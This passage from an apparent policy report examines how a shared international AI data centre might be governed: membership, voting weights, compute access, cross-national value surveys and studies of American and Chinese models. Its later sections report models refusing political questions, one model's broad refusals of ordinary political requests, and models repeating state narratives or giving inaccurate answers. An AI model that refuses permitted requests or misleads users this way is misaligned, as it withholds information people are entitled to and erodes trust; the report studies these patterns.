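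GPAI's values test is flexible enough that Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, is a member, presumably because no existing member objected. Passing the test therefore depends more on what a government is prepared to endorse, and how much the other members want it to join, than on how it governs. The preamble to the Council of Europe's (2024) convention on AI and human rights similarly refers to extending cooperation to other states that share the same values.

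Equal votes in WAICO do not give members equal influence. The secretariat is in Shanghai and the Chinese government is the treaty's depositary. Sytnik points out that the treaty has no compulsory rotation of posts between regions, no permanent independent scientific body and no binding arbitration. It also does not cap the share of the budget that can come from a single donor. If China paid for most of the staff and projects, it could decide what reached the council without winning a vote. Western commentators tend to treat the organisation as a show, according to The Business Times' *Waico*.

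A country that joins one bloc may also lose its place in another. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain coalition, in June and became a founder of WAICO in July. WAICO's treaty allows this. But Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that it could exclude countries from the American coalition if they also join the rival Chinese system. If the United States carried out that threat, countries that need American chips would in practice be unable to join WAICO, even though it is formally open to every state.

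Neither GPAI nor WAICO has described any pooled compute. If all 46 countries paid GPAI's dues, they would raise €920,000 a year, enough for only a little over 20 H100-equivalents at New Carlisle's cost of about $48,000 each. Both organisations are useful precedents for admission rules, but they offer little evidence on whether dozens of states could run a frontier data centre together.

### Computing time without a vote

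Poorer countries might still get computing time from facilities they don't control. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a UN advisory body proposed a network of centres that would offer researchers and social entrepreneurs expertise, data and compute, and a global fund that could help pay for shared computing. Neither proposal would have given the recipients any say over frontier training.

Governments acted first on the cheaper recommendations. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly passed resolution 79/325, which set the terms for a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue was to start in Geneva in July 2026, according to the MGIMO AI Centre (2026), part of a Moscow university. The panel writes reports and the dialogue consists of meetings, so neither supplies computer chips.

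At the India AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking governments to create the fund. His target was $3 billion, mostly for basic skills and infrastructure. Spending all of it on a data centre would buy about 62,000 H100-equivalents at New Carlisle's cost, less than a twentieth of what Colossus 2 has.

More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's declaration. It came with a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which supports wider access to AI resources but is voluntary and doesn't commit anyone to providing a set amount of computing time. India's own programme was more concrete but served only India. The government was already providing about 38,000 chips to start-ups, researchers and public bodies at subsidised rates, and it announced another 20,000 during the summit.

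Switzerland's foreign ministry launched a small international scheme, the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN), in Davos in January 2024. Its launch partners included the technical universities in Zurich and Lausanne and Data Science Africa, a network of African researchers. ICAIN connects researchers working on problems such as agriculture and climate with existing supercomputers, rather than building data centres. It mainly uses Alps in Lugano, which has more than 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Swiss scientists and the national weather service also use Alps.

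With a hypothetical allocation of 1% of Alps, or 100 chips, for a whole year, ICAIN's users could do a little over 10²⁴ FLOP of training at the speed assumed earlier for an H100. That is about a sixteenth of the compute used to train GPT-4. It would be plenty for adapting an existing model to several African languages, but far too little to build a competitor to the leading models.

China has so far promised WAICO's poorer members more training than hardware. Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 places on AI courses for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Sytnik also lists centres for applying AI and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. This aid could be valuable, and a good flood warning may help Mozambique more than a share in a training run. The aid also makes recipients more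 reliant on Chinese suppliers.

A shared frontier facility could easily be more generous than any of these schemes. If its members reserved 5% of a site the size of Colossus 2 for other countries, those countries would have about 74,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twice what India was offering its own researchers before the summit. Writing the percentage into the treaty, as LUMI's owners did with their shares, would make the reserve harder to withdraw than an annual gift. The reserve could also compensate people who are harmed by the facility's decisions but have no vote, though it wouldn't give them any power to prevent the harm.

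### What universal membership would gain and risk

At WAICO's launch, Guterres argued for universal membership, saying "Every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). The UN advisory body looked at seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that in 2024 seven countries took part in all of them, while 118, most of the world's countries, took part in none. A government that helped to write a rule is more likely to obey it, and has less reason to help others get round it by hosting unregistered chips.

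This second benefit depends on who would otherwise stay out. Dominica, with about 70,000 people, can't build a rival to a shared facility, while the United States and China have 82% of the world's compute between them. A treaty can include almost every state and still lack the members that matter most. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and all four have nuclear weapons. Similarly, a shared facility with 190 members would be very legitimate, but without the United States and China it might not slow anyone down.

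Even if every country could join, someone would have to decide what counts as a country. Taiwan has no seat at the UN and could hardly join an organisation whose treaty depositary is the Chinese government. Universal membership on UN terms would therefore exclude Taiwan, which makes almost all of the most advanced processors.

Deadlock is a serious danger with so many members. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has 166 members and decides by consensus. Its founding agreement allows a vote, with one vote per member, when consensus fails, as the Third World Network, an advocacy group, points out. But members almost never vote, and most developing countries oppose changing this practice because it protects them from deals that others make without them. Every member would have to accept any change to the consensus rule itself, according to Naidu's *WTO Reform Proposals on Decision Making* (2026).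 The United States alone has halted the WTO's appeals court by refusing to agree to new judges, as Sean Flynn notes on a blog about intellectual property.

If every large training run at a shared AI facility needs the members' approval, a deadlock means a pause. People who worry about AI safety might welcome that, but the chips would lose value while they sat idle, and developers outside the facility would carry on. If runs continue unless the members agree to stop them, a single state could keep a dangerous run going. The members would do better to let a minority pause a run briefly and require a larger vote to extend the pause.

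WAICO's fallback of a two-thirds vote makes deadlock less likely. If all 38 members voted, 26 could carry a decision. But a country that loses such a vote may ignore it. The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its AI panel on 12 February 2026, after the United States asked for a recorded vote (UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*). The vote was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. A panel of scientists can work without American approval, but a shared facility couldn't train much if the country with most of the world's compute refused to take part.

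Leaks also become more likely as the number of members grows. Suppose each member has a 1% chance every year of leaking the model weights, independently of the others. A project with nine members would then have about a 9% chance of a leak each year, and one with all 193 UN states about 86%. This is the best argument against giving every member a copy of the weights, but a weaker one against giving every member a vote, because a government can vote on releasing a model without holding its weights. Members would still need enough information about the model to vote sensibly, and some of that would be secret too.

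Universal membership would also give autocracies a lot of votes. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024, and calculated that 72% of the world's people lived in the autocracies, including India, which it classes as an "electoral autocracy". By V-Dem's count, weighting votes by population would give autocracies an even larger share. How much this matters depends on the subject of the vote. An autocracy may be as keen as a democracy to stop terrorists from getting a dangerous model, but it may have very different views on using one to monitor dissidents.

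### How much should India, Luxembourg and the United States count?

A shared data centre could admit every country and still give a few of them nearly all the power, so who can join is a separate question from how much influence each member has. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* separates the size of the membership from the distribution of votes, the majority needed, and special arrangements such as permanent seats.

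The table shows each country's share of the votes in a facility with 193 members. The investment column assumes that countries contribute in proportion to the size of their economies. The last column gives their votes in the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where a country's financial quota largely determines its voting power. The figures are approximate.

| | One state, one vote | By population | By investment | IMF votes |
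|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.5% | 18% | 3.5% | 2.6% |
| Luxembourg | 0.5% | 0.008% | 0.08% | 0.3% |
| United States | 0.5% | 4% | 26% | 16.5% |

UN bodies usually give each state one vote, which favours small countries. Under this rule, a resident of Luxembourg would have about 2,100 times as much voting power as a resident of India. In a body of 193 states, the 129 least populous could form a two-thirds majority with less than a tenth of the world's population. The rule is hard to defend as a way of giving all affected people a say, although it does protect small countries from being ignored.

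Weighting votes by population comes closest to Goodin's principle if everyone has a similar stake. India and China would together have about 35% of the votes, enough to block any decision that needed two thirds. The United States would have 4% of the votes while supplying most of the chips, and realistically, it would not agree to that.

Weighting votes by investment gives the United States a reason to join, and is normal when partners share the cost of equipment. But the weights have little to do with who bears the consequences, since each person in Luxembourg would count for about as much as 50 people in India. The result depends heavily on what counts as investment. If members counted existing compute, the United States would have 72% of the vote, enough to pass a two-thirds decision alone. If contributions were based on the size of the economy, it would need partners such as Germany and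 Japan to block one. At the IMF, the United States can block the most important decisions alone with 16.5% of the vote, because they require 85%.

India does badly under both common voting systems, with 0.5% of the votes in one and 3.5% in the other. In WAICO, it would currently have the same voting power as Dominica. Sytnik thinks India might still join if the organisation proved truly multilateral and gave members real influence over decisions.

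In the Council of the EU, most decisions need the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population. A shared facility could also require support from a majority of members that together provide most of the investment, so that neither the United States nor a large group of small countries could act alone. India would gain little from this rule unless it also counted population.

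Another compromise is to let every member vote for a smaller board. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency with 193 members, elects its council in three rounds, and each state has one vote in each round. The first round fills seats for states of "chief importance" in air transport, the second for the largest contributors to air transport facilities, and the third for states that represent the world's regions (ICAO's *Elections of the Council*). A shared AI facility could similarly reserve seats for the countries with the most compute, the largest contributors and each region. The United States could expect a seat in the first group and India might win one in the first or the third, while Luxembourg would mostly have to wait its turn. No country would be guaranteed a seat, however. Russia lost its place on the aviation council in the 2022 election, seven months after it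 invaded Ukraine, but remained a member of the organisation.

The voting rule could also depend on the decision. Investors could reasonably have most of the votes on budgets and suppliers, since most of the money at risk is theirs. They have a much weaker claim to decide alone whether to release a model's weights or punish outsiders for training one, so population should count in those votes.

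## How much do values differ between countries, civilisations and the AI systems they build?

The voting rules considered so far count states, people or money. A shared facility could instead give seats to civilisations, which would make sense if the world's deepest disagreements were between a few major cultures. Social scientists have measured values across countries for more than forty years, and their results only partly support that idea. Researchers recently asked American and Chinese AI models similar questions and found a different pattern.

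### Seats for civilisations

In *The Clash of Civilizations and the Remaking of World Order* (1996), the American political scientist Samuel Huntington predicted that culture and religion would be the main sources of conflict after the Cold War. He defined a civilisation as the broadest group people identify with, short of humanity as a whole. He divided the world into Western, Orthodox, Islamic, Hindu, Sinic (Chinese), Japanese, Latin American and possibly African civilisations, and sometimes added a Buddhist one.

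Huntington also proposed giving each major civilisation a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. China and Russia already had seats, and Japan and India would get them. Africa, Latin America and the Muslim countries would each have a seat that rotated among their leading states, with regional and Islamic organisations choosing the states. The West would have two seats, one for the United States and one for the European Union.

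A board with these nine seats would represent far more of humanity than Forethought's nine founders would. But a resident of Japan would have about twelve times the voting power of a resident of India, and a single seat would have to represent the whole Muslim world. The Organisation of Islamic Cooperation has 57 members, including Saudi Arabia and Iran, which have backed opposite sides in several wars. Whichever government held the seat would probably use it in its own interest.

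The borders between civilisations are also unclear. Türkiye is mostly Muslim, but it belongs to NATO, has applied to join the EU and already takes part in Europe's shared supercomputers. Huntington called it a "torn country". Most Indonesians are Muslim too, but Indonesia has no single state religion, and its closest regional partners include mostly Buddhist Thailand and the mostly Catholic Philippines. India would get the Hindu seat although it has around 200 million Muslims, more than almost any other country.

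In *Identity and Violence* (2006), the economist Amartya Sen drew heavily on India to argue against classifying people by civilisation. His main objection was that everyone belongs to many groups at once and chooses which matters most in each situation. A Muslim programmer in Bengaluru is also an Indian, an employee, and perhaps a mother and a union member. She may well agree with a Hindu colleague, and disagree with a Muslim factory owner, about whether her employer may use AI to monitor her. Sen also denied that tolerance and public debate are Western inventions, citing Indian examples such as the Mughal emperor Akbar's defence of religious freedom in the 1590s.

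Huntington could reply that he never denied these other loyalties, and that religion and culture outweigh them when people feel threatened. That may be true in a war, but it is a poor reason to allocate seats in a shared data centre by religion and culture, because doing so would encourage governments to treat every dispute as a clash of cultures.

China's government also uses the language of civilisations, but to argue that countries should not impose their values or models on others. Xi Jinping made this request in 2023 when he launched the Global Civilization Initiative, which also calls for respect for the diversity of civilisations. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese proposal to make 10 June the International Day for Dialogue among Civilizations. Jackson and Medvedev (2024) report in *Worldwide divergence of values* that Chinese politicians have criticised countries that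 "forcibly promote the concept and system of Western democracy and human rights".

Beijing wants other members to promise not to judge its political system, and many governments would happily sign that. It isn't asking for seats to be allocated by civilisation, since WAICO gives each state one vote. The weakness of such a promise is that it lets each government define its own civilisation's values. Taiwan shares much of China's cultural heritage, yet it holds free elections and legalised same-sex marriage in 2019.

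### How far apart are countries?

The most widely used data come from the World Values Survey, which began in 1981. Its researchers question random samples of adults in each country, as *Emancipating Sexuality* explains, and repeat the survey every few years. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed the answers into a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values and reflects attitudes to religion, family and authority. The other runs from survival values, which put security first, to self-expression values, which put personal freedom first.

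The 2023 version of the map sorts countries into eight groups, according to *Cultural values and digital gap*, and these don't match Huntington's list. The map splits his West into three groups (English-speaking, Protestant European and Catholic European), puts Japan in a Confucian group with China, and places much of Africa in a group with much of the Islamic world. A committee that allocated seats from the map would therefore produce a different board from one that used Huntington's list.

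Each country is a single point on this map, which hides how much its citizens disagree with one another. In 2020, Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues addressed this with a score for cultural distance, adapted from an index in genetics that compares the difference between two populations with the variation inside them. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* describes the cultural version as a comparison with what would be expected if people learned freely from everyone in both populations. The score in theory runs from 0, when the two groups give the same range of answers, to 1, when they have nothing in common.

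For a yes-or-no question and two groups of equal size, the score is

(p₁ − p₂)² ÷ 4p(1 − p),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares saying yes in each group and p is their average. Suppose 70% of Arvanians and 30% of Belmorans agree that children should obey their parents without question. The score is 0.16, which means that 16% of the variation lies between the two countries and 84% inside them. Two Arvanians picked at random would give the same answer 58% of the time, and an Arvanian and a Belmoran 42% of the time.

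*Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* reports that Muthukrishna's team compared the United States and China with other countries and found cultural distances from 0.10 to 0.20. Scores within a single country reached 0.12, so some groups of fellow citizens are further apart than the closest of those pairs of countries. Even at 0.20, four-fifths of the variation is within countries. The original scores used fairly old survey data, from 2005 and 2010, according to *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*.

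Even a modest cultural distance can matter. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* reports that among four groups of herders in Kenya, groups that were further apart culturally cooperated less with each other. This may not hold for governments, which have lawyers and inspectors.

### Values are diverging, mostly on a few subjects

Jackson and Medvedev examined whether countries' values were becoming more alike. They used answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 to the 40 questions that appeared in every round of the World Values Survey. They put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how widely the countries' averages were spread. The spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions.

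The overall change was small. Jackson and Medvedev estimate that the spread, measured as a standard deviation, rose by about 0.004 from one round to the next. That adds up to about 0.024 from the first round to the seventh, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the larger changes were on sex, family and the end of life.

| Question | Growth in spread between countries, first to last round |
|---|---|
| Is homosexuality justifiable? | 141% |
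| Is prostitution justifiable? | 94% |
| Is euthanasia justifiable? | 61% |
| Is obedience important in a child? | 42% |

Attitudes to obedience in children and to divorce are part of what Welzel calls emancipative values, which *Effect of emancipative values on life satisfaction across different levels of democracy* breaks down into voice, autonomy, choice and equality. Rich Western countries moved towards these values much faster than others. The share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18% in Australia but rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. Tolerance of divorce rose in both countries, from 0.45 to 0.74 in Australia but only from 0.10 to 0.15 in Pakistan.

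Rising income alone doesn't explain the difference. Income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, from a similar starting point. Acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half.

The divergence has also slowed. Jackson and Medvedev found that values in a fixed set of 33 countries were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but that the differences did not change significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s. They warn that the result could differ with other questions. Hardly any of their strongest findings concern subjects that a data centre's board would vote on.

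Jackson and Medvedev also tested what predicts whether two countries hold similar values. In the latest round, the strongest predictor was similar income, with a standardised effect of 0.59. Geographical closeness came next at 0.35, up from 0.16 in the first round, followed by religion at 0.15. This partly supports Huntington, since neighbours and countries with the same religion tend to hold similar values, but similar income is a stronger predictor than either.

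Similar political rights had an effect of only 0.07 after controlling for the other factors. This weakens the case for a club of democracies based on shared values. India and Sweden may both accept elections and independent courts, which is a good reason to trust them with certain powers, but their citizens don't agree about much else.

Disagreement within countries has grown in some and shrunk in others, with no general trend. Countries whose citizens disagree more tend to have averages closer to the rest of the world's; Jackson and Medvedev give India and South Africa as examples. Citizens of China and Ghana have instead come to agree more with each other, while their countries' averages have moved further from the rest of the world's. A national average is therefore a poorer guide to the values of Indians than to those of Chinese people, and a delegate who claimed to represent Indian values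 would leave out many Indians.

### Nearly everyone would save the larger group

In the Moral Machine, an online experiment published in 2018, visitors chose whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. People from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* lists nine preferences that people around the world shared. The three strongest were to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

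These preferences differed in strength between three clusters of countries. The Western cluster, roughly North America, Europe and the Commonwealth, had the strongest preference for saving the larger group. The Eastern cluster, mostly in Asia, had a weaker preference for saving the young over the old. The Southern cluster covers Central and South America and places with historical links to France.

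These clusters also cut across Huntington's civilisations. The Eastern cluster includes Japan and Taiwan, but also Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* found a comparable difference in a separate study, in which Japanese respondents cared much more than British ones about protecting pedestrians. It suggested that a sense of social responsibility might explain this, but so might lower car ownership and recent news about elderly drivers. The difference may therefore not be entirely a matter of long-standing culture.

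The Moral Machine's sample is weaker than the World Values Survey's, because people chose to visit the site and were disproportionately young men. Many also left early. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* used a dataset of 1.3 million respondents, but only 51,122 met its requirements of answering all 13 dilemmas and taking part only once. The clusters are also based on national averages. The original researchers found that a respondent's sex, age, income or religion made little difference to the result, but people within a country may still have disagreed.

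The same team later ran a more conventional test, reported in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020). They collected 70,000 responses in ten languages to three versions of the trolley problem, in which one person must die to save several. In every country, people were more willing to divert a trolley onto a track with one person on it than to push that person in front of it. The share of people who accepted each sacrifice varied a lot between countries, and was lower where friends and partners are hard to replace. One explanation is that someone who is willing to sacrifice people looks like a bad friend, which is more damaging in such places.

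On such questions, countries mostly agree on which outcome is better but differ on how strongly they prefer it. Two governments that weigh those preferences differently might program a self-driving car differently in rare cases, but both would still want it to brake.

### An average is not a government

A country's negotiators may hold quite different positions from its average citizen. Most Germans who played the Moral Machine preferred to spare the young, but an ethics commission appointed by the German transport minister had ruled in 2017 that driverless cars must not choose between people by age, on the principle that every life counts equally.

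Some places with their own averages in values surveys don't run their own foreign policy. The World Values Survey reports Hong Kong separately, for example, but Beijing would cast its vote in any shared facility. Governments can also change course much faster than the public's values change. The American government agreed to AI talks with China in 2024, dropped them after an election and resumed them in 2026, and American values are unlikely to have changed twice in that time.

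The most important gap in the data concerns politics. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the World Values Survey has no answers from Chinese participants to some questions, including those about security and political regimes. Researchers can therefore compare Chinese and American views on divorce in detail, but they know much less about what people in China think of one-party rule.

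### American answers from Chinese models

On everyday morality, most of the evidence suggests that AI models do not absorb the values of the countries that make them. If they did, a shared model would have a serious conflict built in.

Haslett and colleagues gave two questionnaires to ten American and ten Chinese models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen. One had 36 statements about moral concerns such as care, loyalty, authority and purity. The other was the part of the World Values Survey where people rate 19 actions, such as divorce and terrorism, from "never justifiable" to "always justifiable". Each model answered 20 times under each set of conditions, in English and in Chinese. The researchers compared the answers with those of 517 Chinese and 515 American people on the moral questionnaire, and 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people on the survey.

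The similarity scale runs from 1 (the same pattern of high and low ratings) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the opposite pattern). All 20 models were more similar to Americans than to Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, the gap between the two similarity scores was about 0.30. It was roughly 0.32 for American models and 0.29 for Chinese ones, so a model's country of origin hardly mattered. On the moral questionnaire, the gap was about 0.18, with no detectable difference between American and Chinese models.

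The gap came from a few topics. Americans and the models rated care for others very highly, while Chinese participants gave it average ratings. The models and the Americans were also more tolerant of homosexuality and casual sex, and less tolerant of corporal punishment and of claiming government benefits dishonestly. Haslett and colleagues suspect that the gap arose partly because models are trained on web text, about half of which is in English, and partly because companies train new models on the output of older American ones. They can't confirm either cause, since developers keep their training data secret.

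A country's average can be a poor guide to its citizens' values. On the moral questionnaire, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people, because answers varied so much within China.

Other studies have found more Chinese values in Chinese models. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared models on the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede's dimensions of culture, such as "power distance", the acceptance of hierarchy. When researchers prompted each model in its home language, Qwen's answers matched Chinese values on every dimension, while DeepSeek's showed as little acceptance of hierarchy as those of American models. This is weaker evidence about the effect of a model's origin than the study of 20 models, because it covered only two Chinese models. It also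 prompted them in Chinese and the others in English, so some of the difference may come from the language.

*Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek rated achievement and power lower than Gemini and ChatGPT did. The estimated effect was −2.08, with an interval from −5.28 to −0.10, so the true difference could be very large or close to zero. The study also tested for a difference in only one direction, which makes it easier to call a result significant.

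A model can also predict opinions that its developers' country doesn't share. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025) tested how well models could guess individual Americans' and Chinese people's answers to survey questions. On most subjects the models did about equally well. The clearest exception was American opinion on abortion, where the Chinese model DeepSeek was right 53% of the time and no other model did better than 46%.

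### Descriptions of nearly 4,000 people

In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to ordinary chatbot use than a questionnaire. In late 2024, they had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people, from activists to generals, in up to six languages. In a separate conversation, each model then rated how favourable its own description was.

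This method showed clearer differences between countries. Western models described people associated with human rights, equality and minorities more favourably. Chinese models described critics of China particularly harshly. When the researchers compared Chinese models prompted in Chinese with American models prompted in English, the largest differences were in descriptions of Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, which were more favourable from the American models. The Chinese models gave more favourable descriptions of Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

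The biggest outliers were two Gulf models, Jais from the United Arab Emirates and Silma from Saudi Arabia, which differed more from the Western models than the Chinese and Russian models did. Two small models are weak evidence about a whole region. But the Emirates belong to the American supply-chain coalition and China doesn't, which suggests that the United States isn't choosing partners based on their chatbots' answers about equality.

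Models from the same country also differed considerably. Google's Gemini was more favourable to progressive figures than other American models were, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty. Among Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen leaned towards sustainability and disadvantaged groups, and Baidu's towards central planning. Buyl and colleagues think Baidu builds for the domestic market and Alibaba for an international one. A company's customers may therefore shape its model as much as its home country does.

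Models' diplomatic positions don't reliably match those of the governments of the countries where they were built. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) compared decisions by Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT with those of delegates to the UN General Assembly. The closest matches were with countries in Latin America and in western and central Africa, and even those were fairly weak.

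### What Chinese law requires

Chinese models differ sharply from American ones on a narrow range of political subjects, and the Chinese state contributes directly to this difference. China's rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity (Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*).

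China's official list of core socialist values has twelve items: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship. Most governments could sign that list. They disagree about what the words mean and who decides, so agreeing on a list of values would settle very little.

China enforces the list through more specific requirements. Under Article 17, a company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China before release. According to the agency, 238 services did so in 2024. Under technical guidance from that year, a model should refuse at least 95% of the questions in a forbidden set and at most 5% of those in a permitted set. From April to July 2025, the agency also ran a campaign in which companies improved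 their filters for political and pornographic content.

The rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they would probably not cover a shared model that only laboratory staff or foreign users could access. Any version for the Chinese public would have to comply, whatever the other members thought.

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, in 100 separate conversations each. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

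The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models weren't simply worse or more cautious in general. The model that refused least, ChatGLM, was the only Chinese one released before the rules took effect. The rules are the most plausible main explanation for the refusals, but Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved that the rules caused them, because ChatGLM also had a university background and censorship had already removed much material from the Chinese web.

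Censorship can also affect harmless subjects. DeepSeek refused to give the researchers travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because a slogan praising Mao Zedong is written on a nearby hillside.

### Washington's test of DeepSeek

In September 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones, according to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The test used 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

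DeepSeek V3.1 repeated the Chinese Communist Party's misleading claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, while the American models did so in 2% to 3% of theirs, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Saying "four times as many" makes the difference sound more dramatic than the percentages do, since most of DeepSeek's answers didn't repeat the claims.

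CAISI isn't neutral. In the same announcement, the American commerce secretary called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. In its AI Action Plan, the government had asked for tests of whether Chinese models follow state narratives, as South China Morning Post's *Tech war* reported, but it didn't ask for equivalent tests of American models. But CAISI's findings agree with those of the academics Pan and Xu, so the bias is probably more in the choice of questions than in the results.

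The US government also has preferences about what AI models say. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's standard of ideological neutrality, and singled out diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma to avoid. The order is far weaker than the Chinese law, because companies can still sell other models to everyone else. But it would give an American delegation a position to defend when members of a shared facility wrote their model specification.

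### The same question in two languages

Language makes a large difference on political questions. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that this Chinese model, released in November 2025, agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. These scores aren't comparable with the DeepSeek ones, because the Kimi evaluation used more questions. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, which tested a newer model, covered only capabilities and cost, so it doesn't show whether the pattern has changed.

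*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), an independent study, reports a similar split. Six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered the user when asked the same questions in Chinese. GLM-Z1, a Chinese model, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 English questions, including provocative ones about the Tiananmen Square massacre. In Chinese it refused to discuss Tiananmen, censorship or Hong Kong. The model evidently had the facts in both languages, and its training determined when it would give them.

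Pan and Xu, by contrast, found that the language of the question mattered less than where the model came from. They tested mostly older models and measured refusals, whereas CAISI counted agreement with official claims. Newer Chinese developers with many foreign users also have a commercial reason to relax their filters in English. Language matters less on everyday morality. Haslett and colleagues found that using a person's own language raised a model's similarity to that person by about 0.04 on the World Values Survey questions, as did telling the model it had the same nationality. Both effects are small next to the gap of 0.30.

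The wording and format of a question can also change the result. Buyl and colleagues avoided questionnaires because models are sensitive to small changes in a prompt and to the order of multiple-choice answers. Five of the 20 models tested by Haslett and colleagues refused some survey questions every time, such as whether abortion is justifiable, so that comparison had to exclude those models. Some of the five did answer when asked to respond as a person of a particular nationality.

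The small number of models tested limits what anyone can conclude about countries. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compares four Chinese and four American models on 58 matched pairs of political and non-political requests. There are only 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, so if a model's origin made no difference, the most extreme result possible would still turn up by chance one time in 70, however many requests the study used.

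Models can also refuse for different reasons. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested whether 19 recent models would help with claims critical of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting. For ten of them, the compliance rate was less than 10 percentage points below the rate for ordinary political claims. Models from two Chinese developers showed signs of censorship. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied with 83% of the requests critical of China and only 70% of the ordinary ones, so its refusals reflected a general caution about politics. A researcher who counted only refusals might not have been able to tell censorship from caution or safety measures.

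### Which disagreements are large?

The table compares the main subjects. The sizes are rough judgements, because the studies used different scales.

| Subject | People in different countries | American and Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Saving more lives rather than fewer | Small: the same preference almost everywhere, but stronger in some places | Not compared in these studies |
| Homosexuality, divorce and abortion | Large between the West and much of the world, and wider than in the 1980s | Small |
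| Care, loyalty and authority | Moderate between China and the United States | Small |
| Chinese leaders, Taiwan and protests | Largely unknown, because Chinese data on political regimes are missing | Large in Chinese, smaller in English |

The subjects that most divide the public are therefore different from those that divide the models. Chinese developers have released models whose answers on sex and family are fairly American, and their government has evidently allowed this, but it checks the models' answers about the Communist Party in detail.

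Political differences are easier for a shared facility to handle than a general clash of civilisations would be. Research by Bladon and Bent, summarised in *We're Cooked!* (2026), suggests that geopolitical bias enters a model largely after its basic training and that the language of the prompt then amplifies it. If so, members could train one base model together and leave most of the politics to fine-tuning, as Goldstein and Salib suggest. The base model would still favour some values over others, and members from outside the West might object to its answers about the family even if China didn't.

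Most of the decisions in earlier sections, such as how large a training run may be or who can inspect the chips, don't depend on any subject in the table. None of the surveys covered these decisions, so they don't show whether Indians and Americans would disagree about them. The model specification does depend on subjects in the table, because members would have to settle what the model may say about rulers, borders and dissidents. The Chinese government has little room to compromise on this, since some of the answers concern its own right to rule.

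## Must countries share values to govern AI together?

If the American and Chinese governments can't agree on what a model may say about Tiananmen Square, it may seem hopeless to ask them to run one together. The argument behind this view has three steps:

1. States that jointly control an AI facility have to decide together how people may use its models.
2. Those decisions rest on values, such as how much free speech matters compared with public order.
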